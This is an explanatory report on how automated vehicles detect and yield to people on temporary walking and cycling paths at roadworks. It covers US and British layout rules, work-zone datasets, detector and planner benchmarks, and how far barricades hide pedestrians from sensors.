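# Automated vehicles and people walking or cycling on temporary paths at roadworks: detection, alerting and yielding

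## What is an encroaching temporary path, and why is it hard for an automated vehicle?

Roadworks in towns often occupy the pavement (sidewalk) or cycle lane along with part of the road, so the contractor may lay out a temporary route for people walking or cycling. Where there is no spare ground behind the kerb, that route runs in the road. An encroaching path is a temporary walking or cycling route that occupies part of the normal travelled way, which is the part of the road on which vehicles move, excluding shoulders and pavements. Cones, plastic barricades or concrete blocks usually separate the path from the remaining traffic.

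An automated vehicle has a driving system that does the whole driving task, at least on some roads, whereas driver-assistance systems leave a human driver responsible. On a street with an encroaching path, the automated vehicle has to detect that the road has changed, find the people on the path and give way to them where it must. Human drivers mostly manage this with a general idea of what roadworks are for, but an automated vehicle has to rely on sensors, software trained on data that contains few roadworks, and often a map made before the works began.

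### The layouts in the American manual

In the United States, the layouts come from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The eleventh edition covers roadworks in *Part 6 Temporary Traffic Control* (2023). A Standard ("shall") is binding, Guidance ("should") leaves room for engineering judgement, and an Option ("may") only gives permission. Most of the provisions that determine a pedestrian's distance from traffic are Guidance.

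A work zone runs from the first warning sign to the end of the works. An agency that closes a pavement in a work zone can send people on a detour along other existing streets or paths, or on a diversion, which is a temporary route around the works. Only a diversion can encroach, but FHWA prefers to keep pedestrians close to their old route. Pedestrians rarely follow detours and dislike retracing their steps, so agencies should avoid detouring them. Under a Standard, the agency must provide adequate access and walkways where the works affect pedestrians' movement. On a built-up street, the nearest continuous route is usually the strip of road beside the closed pavement, so an engineer who follows the advice properly will often create an encroaching path.

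Part 6 includes 54 model drawings, called typical applications, which engineers adapt to the site. Seven of them deal mainly with people walking or cycling.

| Typical application | What closes | Where people go | Contact with motor traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Pavement | Across to the other pavement (detour), or onto a temporary walkway with ramps (diversion) | A diversion in the kerb lane runs beside moving traffic |
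| 29 | Marked crossing | To another crossing, which may be a temporary one in mid-block | People cross where there was no crossing before |
| 47 | Cycle lane, no detour | Into the adjacent traffic lane | Riders share the lane |
| 48 | Cycle lane, with detour | Along other roads or shoulders | Riders meet traffic on the detour |
| 49 | Shared walking and cycling path | Onto a temporary path at least as wide | Depends on where the path fits |
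| 50 | Shared path, with detour | Along roads or shoulders | Riders join road traffic |
| 51 | Paved shoulder | Onto a temporary paved path | Riders leave the roadside and later rejoin it |

Typical Application 28 is the most relevant drawing here. Its diverted walkway is at least 60 inches (1.5 m) wide, with ramps no steeper than 1 in 12. A device that a blind person can find with a long cane closes off the full width of the old pavement. The drawing omits the signs and tapers for motor traffic, which the engineer has to take from other drawings, so no single drawing shows the finished site.

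Typical Application 29 can add a temporary crossing in the middle of a block. FHWA bans kerb parking for at least 50 feet before it and advises covering or switching off the pedestrian signals at the closed crossing. The centre line and lane lines between the new crossing's edges should also be removed if the work lasts more than three days, but they can stay on shorter jobs. An automated vehicle may therefore meet a crossing that is missing from its map and painted over lane lines that suggest an uninterrupted road, not far from a mapped crossing that is closed.

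For cyclists, the guidance depends on the speed limit and lane width. When a cycle lane closes on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, and conditions do not suit sharing a lane, the agency should consider a separate facility or a detour. At 30 mph or less, under Typical Application 47, riders can move directly into the next lane. If that lane is narrower than 14 feet, a sign may state that they can use all of it. At 14 feet or more, a bicycle warning sign may be used instead, since FHWA treats 14 feet as about the width at which a car and a bicycle can travel side by side. FHWA recommends Typical Application 51 at 45 mph and above, where the closed shoulder was part of a cycle route and a temporary path is available for riders.

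### How close people come to traffic

A temporary path and the traffic lane beside it have to share the width of the road. The agency should keep the path as wide as the existing pavement if practical. If the path can't be 60 inches wide throughout, it should have a 60-by-60-inch space at least every 200 feet so that wheelchair users can pass each other. With those spaces, the notes to Typical Application 28 allow a width of 48 inches. FHWA advises closing a traffic lane if the works would leave it less than 10 feet wide, though 9 feet is an option for short jobs on quiet, slow streets without large trucks. An empty strip between the path and the lane, called a lateral buffer, is optional, and its width is a matter of engineering judgement. On a narrow street, people walking may be separated from passing vehicles by only the thickness of a barricade.

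British rules permit a narrower path than the American notes, which give 1.2 metres (48 inches). In its code of practice for such sites, *Safety at Street Works and Road Works* (2013), the Department for Transport asks for 1.5 metres where possible but accepts 1 metre.

A Standard requires the temporary route to be "detectable", by which FHWA means detectable by a person with a long cane, not by an automated vehicle. FHWA's advice on roads for automated vehicles is in Part 5 of the manual. The edging should run continuously along the path, start no more than 2 inches above the ground and reach at least 8 inches. Tape, rope or plastic chain between cones does not count. Purpose-made pedestrian barricades also have a smooth handrail 32 to 38 inches above the ground, and reflective sheeting wherever drivers can see them. A continuous reflective edge ought to help an automated vehicle too, since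 it is a larger target than a row of cones. But an agency may also use a solid wall of any height above 32 inches, which hides people from the vehicle.

Very little of this equipment will stop a car. FHWA wants engineers to consider a crash-tested temporary traffic barrier when rerouting brings pedestrians and vehicles closer together. Where there is significant potential for vehicles to enter the path, engineers should either install a barrier or move the pedestrians elsewhere. Neither provision sets a speed or traffic volume that triggers it automatically, but FHWA lists general circumstances that favour protection, including stationary work of two weeks or more, expected speeds of 45 mph or more, and operations that place pedestrians or cyclists close to open lanes.

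The binding rules require the barrier to be crashworthy and prohibit using short isolated pieces or an ordinary kerb in its place. Water-filled plastic units can look much like concrete barriers from a moving car, but they have not met the crash requirements, and FHWA advises against relying on them to protect anyone.

Finally, fencing should not restrict sight distance, because a driver who sees a person too late cannot stop in time. FHWA's stopping sight distance, the length of road a vehicle needs to stop after its driver sees a hazard, is 155 feet at 25 mph, 200 feet at 30 mph and 250 feet at 35 mph. Those distances allow for a human driver's reaction time, and an automated vehicle may need less. The rule on fencing sets no maximum height and no setback from the end of the path, so whether a given fence breaks it is again a matter of judgement.

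### An example street

On a street with a 30 mph limit, for example, roadworks might close 200 feet of pavement. Pedestrians use a 60-inch-wide path in the former kerb lane. The cycle lane is also closed, so cyclists merge into the remaining traffic lane, which is 11 feet wide.

This street complies with the manual. The path is wide enough to need no passing spaces, and the 11-foot lane exceeds the 10-foot minimum. Because the lane is narrower than 14 feet, the agency may post the sign that allows cyclists to use its full width. The agency should consider a crash-tested barrier but may decide against one. If the kerb lane was also 11 feet wide, the path leaves 6 feet of it for the devices, any buffer and the works.

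Traffic in the kerb lane has to move over before the path begins. FHWA gives the length of the merging taper, the slanting line of cones that closes a lane, for speeds up to 40 mph as

L = W × S² / 60

where L is the length in feet, W the width of the shift in feet and S the speed in mph. For an 11-foot shift at 30 mph this comes to 11 × 900 / 60, or 165 feet. The nearest warning sign should stand between four and eight times the speed limit ahead of the work zone, measured in feet, so 120 to 240 feet here. Cars merge, cyclists merge and walkers step down from the kerb, all within a couple of hundred feet.

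At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet each second and passes the whole path in about four and a half seconds. A person walking at 4 feet per second needs 50 seconds to cover it. Even in moderate traffic, several vehicles will overtake each walker, and each vehicle has only a few seconds to detect the walker and respond correctly.

### What the path upsets in the vehicle

An automated vehicle usually works through four stages in sequence. Sensing uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to list nearby objects and their positions. Mapping places the vehicle and those objects on a stored map of lanes, kerbs and crossings. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Roadworks disrupt all four stages. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, lists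 lanes that narrow or shift, shoulders that become traffic lanes, closures missing from the map, and workers and machines in unusual places. The study is about driving a car through roadworks, and its layouts are lane changes, merges, exits, detours and forks. What follows about people on a temporary path is largely an inference from the layout of the example street.

The first problem for sensing is a shortage of training examples. Sahu and colleagues compared the public driving datasets that researchers use to train such systems. nuScenes has 40,000 samples but only three classes of work-zone object, and these objects are sparse. BDD100K has 100,000 samples and no work-zone classes. ROADWork, a roadworks dataset, has fifteen. On the example street, the barricades also stand between the car and the people it most needs to detect.

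Then the vehicle has to work out which devices belong together. One published method draws a convex hull around detected objects, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If the software groups cones from both sides of a lane, the hull covers the lane and the software treats the road as blocked. An encroaching path makes grouping harder because it can have two lines of devices, one beside the traffic and one beside the works. If the software grouped both lines together, it would classify the path as part of the building site, where it might treat a child on a scooter as unlikely. Treating the lines as the edges of a driving lane would be worse, because a car could fit into a diverted shared path, which may be 10 feet wide, though not into a path of 60 inches.

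The map is also wrong, because it shows a traffic lane where people now walk. The time available to correct it depends on how long the works last, and FHWA defines short-term stationary work as lasting from one hour to a single day. On jobs of up to three days, it may not be practical to repaint the road or bring in barriers, so the old lines may remain. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier system that switches between following the map, the painted lane lines and the edge of the work zone, but it works only if it picks the right one. On the example street, the map and the painted lines both show the same outdated layout.

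Sahu and colleagues note that many programs for predicting movement assume stable lanes or rely on detailed maps. At roadworks, a woman who walks towards the car along the closed pavement and steps down the ramp into the temporary path moves, for the first second or so, exactly like someone about to cross the road. If the vehicle brakes hard for every such person, it will be a nuisance, and following drivers may run into it. If its software learns to ignore them, it will eventually ignore someone who really is crossing. With the cyclist, the risk is that the software fails to predict a move into the car's lane. The map shows the cycle lane continuing, so the software would naturally predict that the rider will carry straight on, but the barricade forces the rider into the car's lane.

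All of these mistakes carry over into planning, which is also hard because the vehicle has little room to be cautious. An 11-foot lane is too narrow for a car to pass a bicycle with a proper gap, so the vehicle must follow at cycling speed or leave the lane. Whatever right-of-way law requires, the vehicle must also decide how fast to pass people a few feet away behind plastic barriers.

Sahu and colleagues tried to shorten the chain with a single neural network that predicts lane edges, work-zone edges and possible driving paths directly from sensor data. They tested it on 211 routes through roadworks in CARLA, a driving simulator. The Driving Score, out of 100, rises with route completion and falls with collisions and other infractions. Their network scored 63.0 with a camera alone and 64.4 with camera and lidar. It outscored two existing driving models, which scored 59.3 and 26.1, and is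 far smaller than either. Still, scores in the low sixties leave plenty of room for failure, even on routes built around road geometry and without temporary footpaths.

### Casualties and untested designs

The total number of deaths at roadworks is clear, but the details are not. Sahu and colleagues cite 145 pedestrians and cyclists killed in US work zones in 2022. FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026) gives higher official figures for the next two years, with 187 killed in 2023 and 169 in 2024, when work-zone deaths of all kinds totalled 850. The National Safety Council's *Work Zones* splits the 169 into 156 pedestrians and 13 cyclists.

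The pedestrian deaths include road workers on foot as well as members of the public. The Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Work Zone Data* cites an industry report on 2018 data that put the workers' share at up to 38 percent. Applied to 2024, that would mean about 60 workers and nearly 100 other pedestrians. The National Safety Council gives a similar figure, an average of 54 workers on foot struck and killed each year, but it is based on labour statistics that also cover incidents away from public roads. CDC's *Highway Work Zone Safety* gives 136 pedestrian deaths in 2022 and adds that 105 "were workers". If the 105 are among the 136, the public's share is much smaller, but the figure more probably counts worker deaths of every kind. None of these totals shows how many people died on a temporary path, or because there wasn't one.

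The number of injuries is even less certain. Shaw and Oneyear (2021), in *Pedestrian Accommodations in Work Zones*, a review from Iowa State University, estimated 31,900 non-fatal pedestrian injuries a year at US roadworks, costing about $1.7 billion. They reached this estimate by assuming that 15 percent of all non-fatal pedestrian injuries happen there. The only comparable figure they found was Swedish, 30 percent of crashes involving vulnerable road users (people outside a protective vehicle body). Many of the injuries are also falls on bad surfaces with no vehicle involved, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many injuries better driving could prevent.

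The review's main finding was that no eligible study had measured whether a proposed design made anyone safer. Shaw and Oneyear searched for research published between 2004 and mid-2021 and found nine eligible studies. One summarised older work, five dealt with the physical design or management of temporary routes, and three with electronic aids for people with impaired vision. The findings were mostly qualitative and often subjective, with a substantial risk of bias. The official guidance also doesn't tie its designs to traffic speed, traffic volume or the number of people on foot. So the evidence doesn't show whether the 60-inch path on the example street is safer than sending walkers across the road, even when every driver is human. Iowa DOT's *Accommodating vulnerable road users in work zones* (2024) announced a follow-up project by nine states, citing the "current lack of data" as one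 reason.

Sites may also not match the drawings. Shaw and Oneyear call non-compliance widespread, and an adviser to their project reported that in many cities agencies give no notice of a closed pavement and provide no alternative route. Earlier studies in their review describe unmarked closures, very long detours and pedestrians who cut through the works. An automated vehicle that handles Typical Application 28 perfectly will still encounter streets where the pavement ends at a fence and people are walking in the traffic lane, with no barricade to mark where they might be.

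## How does the vehicle recognise that the road layout has changed?

Stored maps rarely show roadworks, so an automated vehicle has to find them as it drives. It detects objects such as cones, signs and fences, joins them into a boundary, gives that boundary priority over the map, and plans a path through.

Recognising a changed road layout has only recently been studied as a task in its own right. In *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi and Rajkumar (2021) defined the problem and its metrics themselves because no standard existed. They added work-zone labels to part of nuScenes, a general driving dataset, and compared three versions of a detection pipeline, using camera images, lidar or both. Lidar gave better accuracy, the camera gave longer range, and the combined version was a compromise between the two. Their data was limited because nuScenes contains only 19 drives through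 roadworks. Larger datasets have followed, but almost every result below comes from roadworks where no members of the public were on a temporary path.

### Detecting cones, signs and fences

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of street images of work zones, with 7,416 pictures of more than 5,000 zones in 18 US cities. The team took about a third of the pictures around Pittsburgh with a phone and picked the rest from road-inspection videos. Nearly all show daylight and fair weather. The team outlined fifteen kinds of object, including cones, drums, fences, barricades and workers.

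Detection is usually scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. Two general-purpose detectors, which search for whatever object the user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2. A standard detector trained on the new images scored 29.9. The 2025 conference version of *ROADWork* reports a gain of 32.2 points over general-purpose methods. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) trained a newer detector on the same images and got 38.0, or 43.2 when they added simulated roadworks.

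That is a large improvement, but the detector that averaged 43.2 scored only 21.0 on small objects, compared with 47.5 on large ones. This matters for driving because a cone looks small in the image when it is far away, which is when the vehicle has the most time to respond. Equipment also differs between cities. When Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues trained a detector on one city and tested it in the others, it scored 13.8 points lower on barricades and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels than a detector trained on every city. Software meant to adapt it to new places did not close the gap.

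Lidar helps vehicles detect solid barriers. Xie and colleagues drove 32 km, by day and by night, through and around a 6–7 km construction site on a German motorway. Their annotators marked objects with 227,399 three-dimensional boxes in more than 12,000 frames. For barriers by day, a lidar detector scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, a camera detector scored 0.39, and a detector using both scored 0.80. At night, the camera detector's score fell to 0.30 and the lidar detector's rose to 0.92.

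Training on ordinary driving data was not enough for the detectors to work well at these roadworks. The lidar detector's average score across all object types was 0.76 after training on data from the site, 0.45 after training only on a general driving dataset, and 0.13 after training only in simulation. It would probably score below 0.76 at other sites, because the training and test segments came from the same stretch of motorway.

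Sural, Sahu and Rajkumar (2026) collected lidar and camera data on cones, barrels and other channelizing devices on US roads for *WorkZone3D*, and wrote software to draw boxes around these objects automatically. Their car carried six lidars and three cameras, according to the paper's supplement. The dataset has 21,650 samples but only three classes of work-zone object.

Signs are harder than barriers because the vehicle has to read them. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues found 360 different texts and 62 different graphics on 8,242 signs, some of them addressed to pedestrians or delivery drivers. An existing text reader got 56 percent of the words right overall but only 13 percent on small signs. Cropping each detected sign and doubling its size raised the small-sign figure to 34.5 percent. The *ROADWork* supplement (2025) shows one commercial self-driving car missing a left-detour sign and another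 keeping to its planned path despite an arrow board. Both examples come from customers' posts on social media, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Reading a row of objects as one line

A cone blocks about a foot of road. A row of cones closes a lane only because drivers read it as a line and stay on their side. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle does not recognise that line. If the cones in a taper stand 30 feet apart, a car 6 feet wide fits between any two of them, and a planner searching for free space will find plenty behind the row.

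Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a site from Chicago dashcam video in *Dash2Sim*, and in simulation one planner steered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck. Similar errors have happened on real roads. Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove into freeway construction zones. Where the closed area contains a temporary path, the same error would put the car among the people walking there.

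Joining too many objects is also a mistake. Shi and Rajkumar's pipeline uses convex hulls, which can make an open lane look blocked. The software can't bridge every gap either, because an encroaching path has real openings. People come out at ramps, driveways and temporary crossings, and a boundary drawn across these openings would hide where the vehicle most needs to expect someone.

The WZPlanner network of Sahu and colleagues learns to draw the boundary directly, rather than grouping objects by a fixed rule. It predicts each line as a series of points from 1.5 to 100 metres ahead, with separate outputs for lane edges and work-zone edges. The first version lacked these separate outputs. When it got the type of a line wrong, it most often labelled a work-zone edge as a lane edge, which is more dangerous than the reverse on an encroaching path.

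Sahu and colleagues scored the lines with F1, which is 1 if the network draws every real line to within half a metre on average and adds no false ones.

| Where they tested the network | Lane edges | Work-zone edges |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns used in training | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Simulated towns it had not seen | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| A real night drive, after training on three other real drives | 0.90 | 0.51 |

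These figures are for the camera version. Adding lidar raised the work-zone score on the real drive to 0.55 but made little difference in simulation. Work-zone edges were harder to detect than lane edges everywhere, and scores fell severely in unfamiliar towns. In one of those towns, the confidence threshold was part of the problem. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the work-zone score from 0.08 to 0.36, which means the network had detected many of the right edges but the higher threshold had filtered them out.

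### Overruling the map

Cones can be present where the road hasn't changed, for example in a car park. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues judged that about 80 percent of their own images showed active work zones. To search other datasets for roadworks, they counted an image only if it had at least three work-zone objects, of at least two kinds, covering a tenth of the picture. About 85 percent of the 411 images this rule selected from BDD100K showed roadworks. They designed the rule for searching archives, where a false alarm does little harm. A vehicle that used the same rule to decide when to stop relying on its map would sometimes do so where there were no roadworks. It would also react late, because the objects would first have to fill a tenth of its view.

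Sahu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier system that switches between the map, the painted lines and the work-zone edge in *Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones*. They tested it on more than 20 layouts specified by Pennsylvania's transport department, in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. They also studied how distance and vehicle speed affect the confidence of work-zone detection, which determines how early the vehicle can switch. Their videos show that a car can get through many kinds of roadworks, but they don't give a failure rate. The abstract doesn't mention pedestrians or cyclists.

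WZPlanner's controller normally steers for the midpoint between the lane edges when it has reliably detected both. Within 25 metres of a detected work zone, it instead follows the path that the network predicts. This switch depends on detecting the works, so if the system misses a row of cones, the car keeps following the lane.

### Choosing a way through

*Dash2Sim* has the most direct test of what happens when the map is wrong. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues turned the ROADWork dashcam videos into 4,244 three-dimensional scenes from 17 US cities, covering about 35 hours of driving. They used 2,201 of these for closed-loop work, in which a planner controls a simulated car and its steering affects what happens next. They held back 512 scenes for the test. The planner receives the positions of nearby objects and road users directly, so it doesn't have to detect anything. Its map comes from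 OpenStreetMap and leaves out the roadworks.

They scored the planners out of 100 in two ways. Under the strict score, the car may use only the lanes the human driver used in the original video. Under the loose score, it may use any mapped lane. The last column repeats the strict test with all other traffic removed.

| Planner | Type | Strict | Loose | Strict, no traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
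| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Hybrid | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

Removing the traffic raised the two best planners' scores by less than five points, so the layout causes most of the difficulty. The planners also failed in different ways. PDM-Closed collided in only 2.2 percent of scenes, but it can't change lanes. At a site in Charlotte, the human driver had used the opposing lane to pass a boom lift. PDM-Closed stalled behind the cones there, while Diffusion Planner and the hybrid went into the wrong lane.

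The difference between the strict and loose scores is the most informative result for a temporary path that encroaches on the road. The hybrid left the permitted area in 17.8 percent of scenes under the strict score and 1.2 percent under the loose one, so most of its departures were into mapped lanes that the human driver had not used. Some of these may have been safe alternatives, because the strict score penalises any route but the driver's. But a temporary path in a former kerb lane is also a mapped lane that human drivers avoid, and the loose score would count a car driving along it as being on permitted road.

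The test probably leaves out some of the hardest sites. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues kept a scene only if the human driver's route scored above 90 when they replayed it on the map. Where roadworks send traffic off the mapped road, a correct drive can fail that check. Errors in matching the scenes to the map also range from 3 to 9 metres, more than the width of most temporary paths.

Training on roadworks helps. The same team tested OneVL, a model that goes straight from a camera image to a planned path, by comparing its predictions with the recorded drives over the next four seconds. Further training on the roadworks scenes cut its average sideways error from 0.31 to 0.11 metres. Before that training, a version that writes out its reasoning had repeatedly generated the claim that there were "no objects in the current scene" needing attention as the car passed work-zone equipment. Training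 on Los Angeles alone improved the predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities, so at least some of what the model learned applies elsewhere.

WZPlanner had a higher Driving Score than the other driving models, but its lead is uncertain. When Sahu and colleagues reanalysed a subset of the routes, counting repeats of one layout in different weather as a single case, the lead over the stronger rival was not statistically significant. That rival also met the full success condition on 37 percent of routes, against 34 percent for the lidar version of WZPlanner. WZPlanner had fewer collisions, 47 against 71, but it also had a separate lidar-based speed control, which may explain part of the difference.

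On the German motorway, Xie and colleagues checked whether planned paths would cross any labelled object, including barriers. Two seconds ahead, the paths did so in 5 to 6 percent of daytime frames. Adding simulated roadworks to the training data reduced the average daytime collision rate from about 2 percent to just over 1 percent. Simulation was useful only as a supplement, because planners trained on it alone missed the human driver's path by 7 to 9 metres on average.

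A different approach is to train a model on how people drive past roadworks. For *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026) put 33 drivers in a simulator and recorded 1,183 encounters with urban roadworks, some with a second person playing a road worker in virtual reality. Their model uses two seconds of driving to predict six possible paths for the car over the next five seconds. The closest of the six was off by 1.09 metres on average. Retraining the model without information about the works and workers raised that error by about 8 percent, and leaving out the driver's steering and pedal inputs raised it by 17 percent.

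This was a prediction of what human drivers do, including their mistakes, and some drivers hit the roadworks. A vehicle that copied the most likely human path would need a separate check that the path was safe. The average prediction error is also about 70 percent of the width of a 60-inch footpath, although some of that error is along the direction of travel rather than to the side.

### People and paths in the datasets

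None of these datasets labels a temporary walking or cycling path. They differ in what else they include.

| Dataset | Roads | Size | People labelled | Pavements and cycle lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROADWork | 18 US cities | 7,416 images | Workers and police officers | Pavements, and a few cycle lanes |
| WorkIng, real part | One German motorway site | Over 12,000 frames | 55 pedestrian tracks, 2 cyclist tracks | None |
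| WorkZone3D | US roads | 21,650 samples | None | None |
| WorkZonePlan, from Sahu and colleagues | Simulated towns and US roads | 149,478 simulated and 5,178 real samples | None | None |
| WZDrive-Data, from Zhang and colleagues | Simulated city streets | 1,183 encounters | Workers | None |
| ROADWork4D, from *Dash2Sim* | 17 US cities | 4,244 scenes | Moving road users | None; the map has traffic lanes only |

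A motorway dataset can show how well lidar and cameras detect barriers at speed and in the dark, and whether a planner can follow a shifted lane. One such dataset, WorkIng, also shows that training on ordinary roads is not enough. But motorway data can't show how the same software would cope with kerbs, ramps, side streets or a mid-block crossing. Vehicles at the German site also drove much straighter than those in a comparable dataset from mixed roads, because barriers confined them.

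Motorway and city sites also differ in who is there on foot. Pedestrians at a motorway site are presumably nearly all workers, and the space behind the barrier is for machines and materials. On a city street with an encroaching path, that space may be full of members of the public. Software trained mainly on motorways could learn that people rarely come out from behind a barrier and wrongly expect the same on a city street.

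ROADWork is closer to what a city vehicle needs because its definition of an active work zone includes works that affect only pedestrians, and its written descriptions record when a fence or barrier blocks the pavement. A vehicle could use that as a clue that people may be walking in the road. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues trained a vision-language model to write such descriptions, but it also described things that weren't there. Giving it a list of detected objects made this less common, but the model then left out parts of the scene. The researchers did not test whether knowing that a pavement is blocked helps a vehicle predict where pedestrians will be.

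### The steps on the example street

On the example street, a car in the kerb lane approaches at 30 mph. If the warning sign stands 240 feet before the taper, the car reaches the taper about five and a half seconds after passing the sign. From the sign, a 28-inch cone at the start of the taper is about 9 pixels tall in a wide-angle camera like the one Sahu and colleagues simulated. Their network shrinks the image first, which leaves the cone less than 4 pixels tall. With the narrow-angle camera that took their real images, the cone would be about 13 pixels tall at the same reduced size, so the choice of lens greatly affects how early the car can react.

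Next, the car has to distinguish the line of barricades beside the traffic from the fence beside the works, only 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) away. WZPlanner's scoring counts a predicted line as correct even when it is half a metre out, which is a third of the path's width. If the car finds the fence but fails to join the barricades into a line, it will treat the path as open road with a few obstacles in it.

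The outdated map and lane markings agree, so the vehicle has to give the barricades more weight than two sources of evidence that look independent. If the handover happens 25 metres from the works, as in WZPlanner, a car at 30 mph would have less than two seconds before it reached the first cone.

Finally, the car has to merge into the remaining 11-foot lane. A planner that can't leave its mapped lane would stop the car behind the cones, which protects the walkers but blocks the traffic behind. One that still treats the kerb lane as open would steer the car towards the path. Even a car that merges correctly may not slow down for the people beside it. When the car is centred in the 11-foot lane, the barricades are about 1.7 metres from its centre line. WZPlanner's speed control reacts only to objects within 1.4 metres of that line, so the car would pass at its normal test speed of 20 mph whether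 the path was empty or crowded.

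## How does it detect people beside or behind barricades?

A car that merges correctly on the example street still has to detect the people on the other side of the barricades, who may be partly hidden. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on ordinary streets and in car parks, where parked cars and other pedestrians hide people, so applying their results to a temporary path is an inference.

### What each sensor measures

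A camera records the light that a person reflects. The image has the colour, texture and outline that software needs to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't measure distance directly. Software can estimate distance from the person's height in the image:

z = f × S / h

where z is the distance, f the camera's focal length in pixels, S the person's assumed height and h their height in the image in pixels. The estimate depends on S. If the software assumes an adult height of 1.75 metres, a child 1 metre tall will seem 1.75 times as far away as they really are.

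Lidar measures positions in three dimensions by day or night, but few of its laser pulses hit a person who is far away. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching or receding. Its picture is much coarser than lidar's, so a person may appear as little more than a single point.

A thermal camera records the heat that people give off, so it doesn't need headlights or daylight. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, published 4,000 pairs of thermal and colour images from roads around Grenoble, taken at temperatures from 3.7 to 30°C. They warn that people stand out less as their surroundings approach body temperature. Fresh asphalt and running engines could cause the same problem at roadworks. They calculated that an adult 50 metres away would be about 29 pixels tall in images from one of their thermal cameras and 41 in images from the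 other. A child 1 metre tall would be about 17 pixels tall in the first and 23 in the second.

A solid panel blocks light, laser pulses and body heat. Radar waves can pass through thin, dry plastic, which is why carmakers can mount radar behind bumpers, but not through metal or water. A water-filled barricade would therefore hide a person from radar too.

### Combining the sensors and following people over time

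Some vehicles run a separate detector for each sensor and then merge the results. Others first merge the camera and lidar data into a shared overhead map, then use one network to detect objects in it. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor at each location.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes to see how well each sensor detects objects the other misses. They recorded which detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

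| Object | Found by both | Found by lidar only | Found by camera only | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 28% | 21% | 14% | 37% |
| Bicycle | 21% | 19% | 14% | 46% |
| Traffic cone | 30% | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| Car | 52% | 20% | 5% | 23% |

Using both sensors helps, since only one of them found about a third of the pedestrians. The last column understates the detectors' performance, because a detection counted only if it overlapped the real object by at least 30 percent when seen from above. For a person about 0.6 metres wide, a position error of roughly 0.3 metres would count as a miss. On a 60-inch path, though, an error that size could make a walker appear to be on the wrong side of the barricade.

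Both detectors missed 5 percent of all objects within 10 metres, 20 percent between 10 and 30 metres, and 35 percent between 30 and 50 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in just over two seconds.

The camera was most useful on its own between 10 and 30 metres, where lidar points are already sparse but small objects are still clear in the image. *CARE* (2026) tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian darted out from behind a parked vehicle and the lidar was limited to a tenth of its usual points. When camera detections helped choose where the lidar scanned, the car detected the person at about 15 metres and braked in every run. When the choice relied on earlier detections alone, the car detected the person at 11.9 metres and braked in three of five runs. The simulation gave the camera people's correct positions with some errors added, so a real camera might help less.

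Detectors work on one moment at a time, so a second program, the tracker, links the detections over time. It predicts where each person will be next, matches new detections to those predictions, and keeps an identity and a speed for each person. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded from the viewpoint of pedestrians and riders of bicycles and scooters, recommends tracking to fill gaps when a detector briefly misses someone small or distant.

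Trackers also lose people. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers walking and using mobility aids in a Montreal car park. One test video had 35 people or groups to follow, but the best combination of detector and tracker created 451 identities. Each time a tracker gives the same person a new identity, it loses the record of where that person was going. This could happen often on a temporary path, as walkers pass behind signs, posts and one another.

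### How much of a person a barricade hides

The barricade's height matters, but so does the sensor's. Suppose a car is centred in the 11-foot lane of the example street and a walker is in the middle of the path. A straight line from the car to the walker crosses the barricades about 69 percent of the way along, however far ahead the walker is. On level ground, the barricade hides everything below a height of

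H − (H − B) / 0.69

where H is the height of the sensor and B the height of the barricade. The sensor heights in this table are assumptions.

| Sensor position | Hidden by a solid 36-inch barricade | Hidden by a solid 48-inch panel |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, 1.8 m | Below 0.5 m | Below 1.0 m |
| Windscreen, 1.4 m | Below 0.7 m | Below 1.1 m |
| Bumper, 0.5 m | Below 1.1 m | Below 1.5 m |

With the lower barricade, a roof sensor sees most of an adult but not the lower legs. With the higher panel, a windscreen camera can't see a child 1 metre tall at all, and a roof sensor sees only the top of the child's head. Solving this would require a higher sensor on the vehicle, a sensor at the roadside, or a lower barricade, because better detection software wouldn't solve it.

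Camera detectors are especially likely to miss pedestrians whose legs are hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight camera detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed 22.5 percent of them. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These figures don't isolate the effect of each joint, because someone with hidden ankles often has hidden knees too. But the pattern suggests that barricades, which hide people from the ground up, make them considerably harder to detect.

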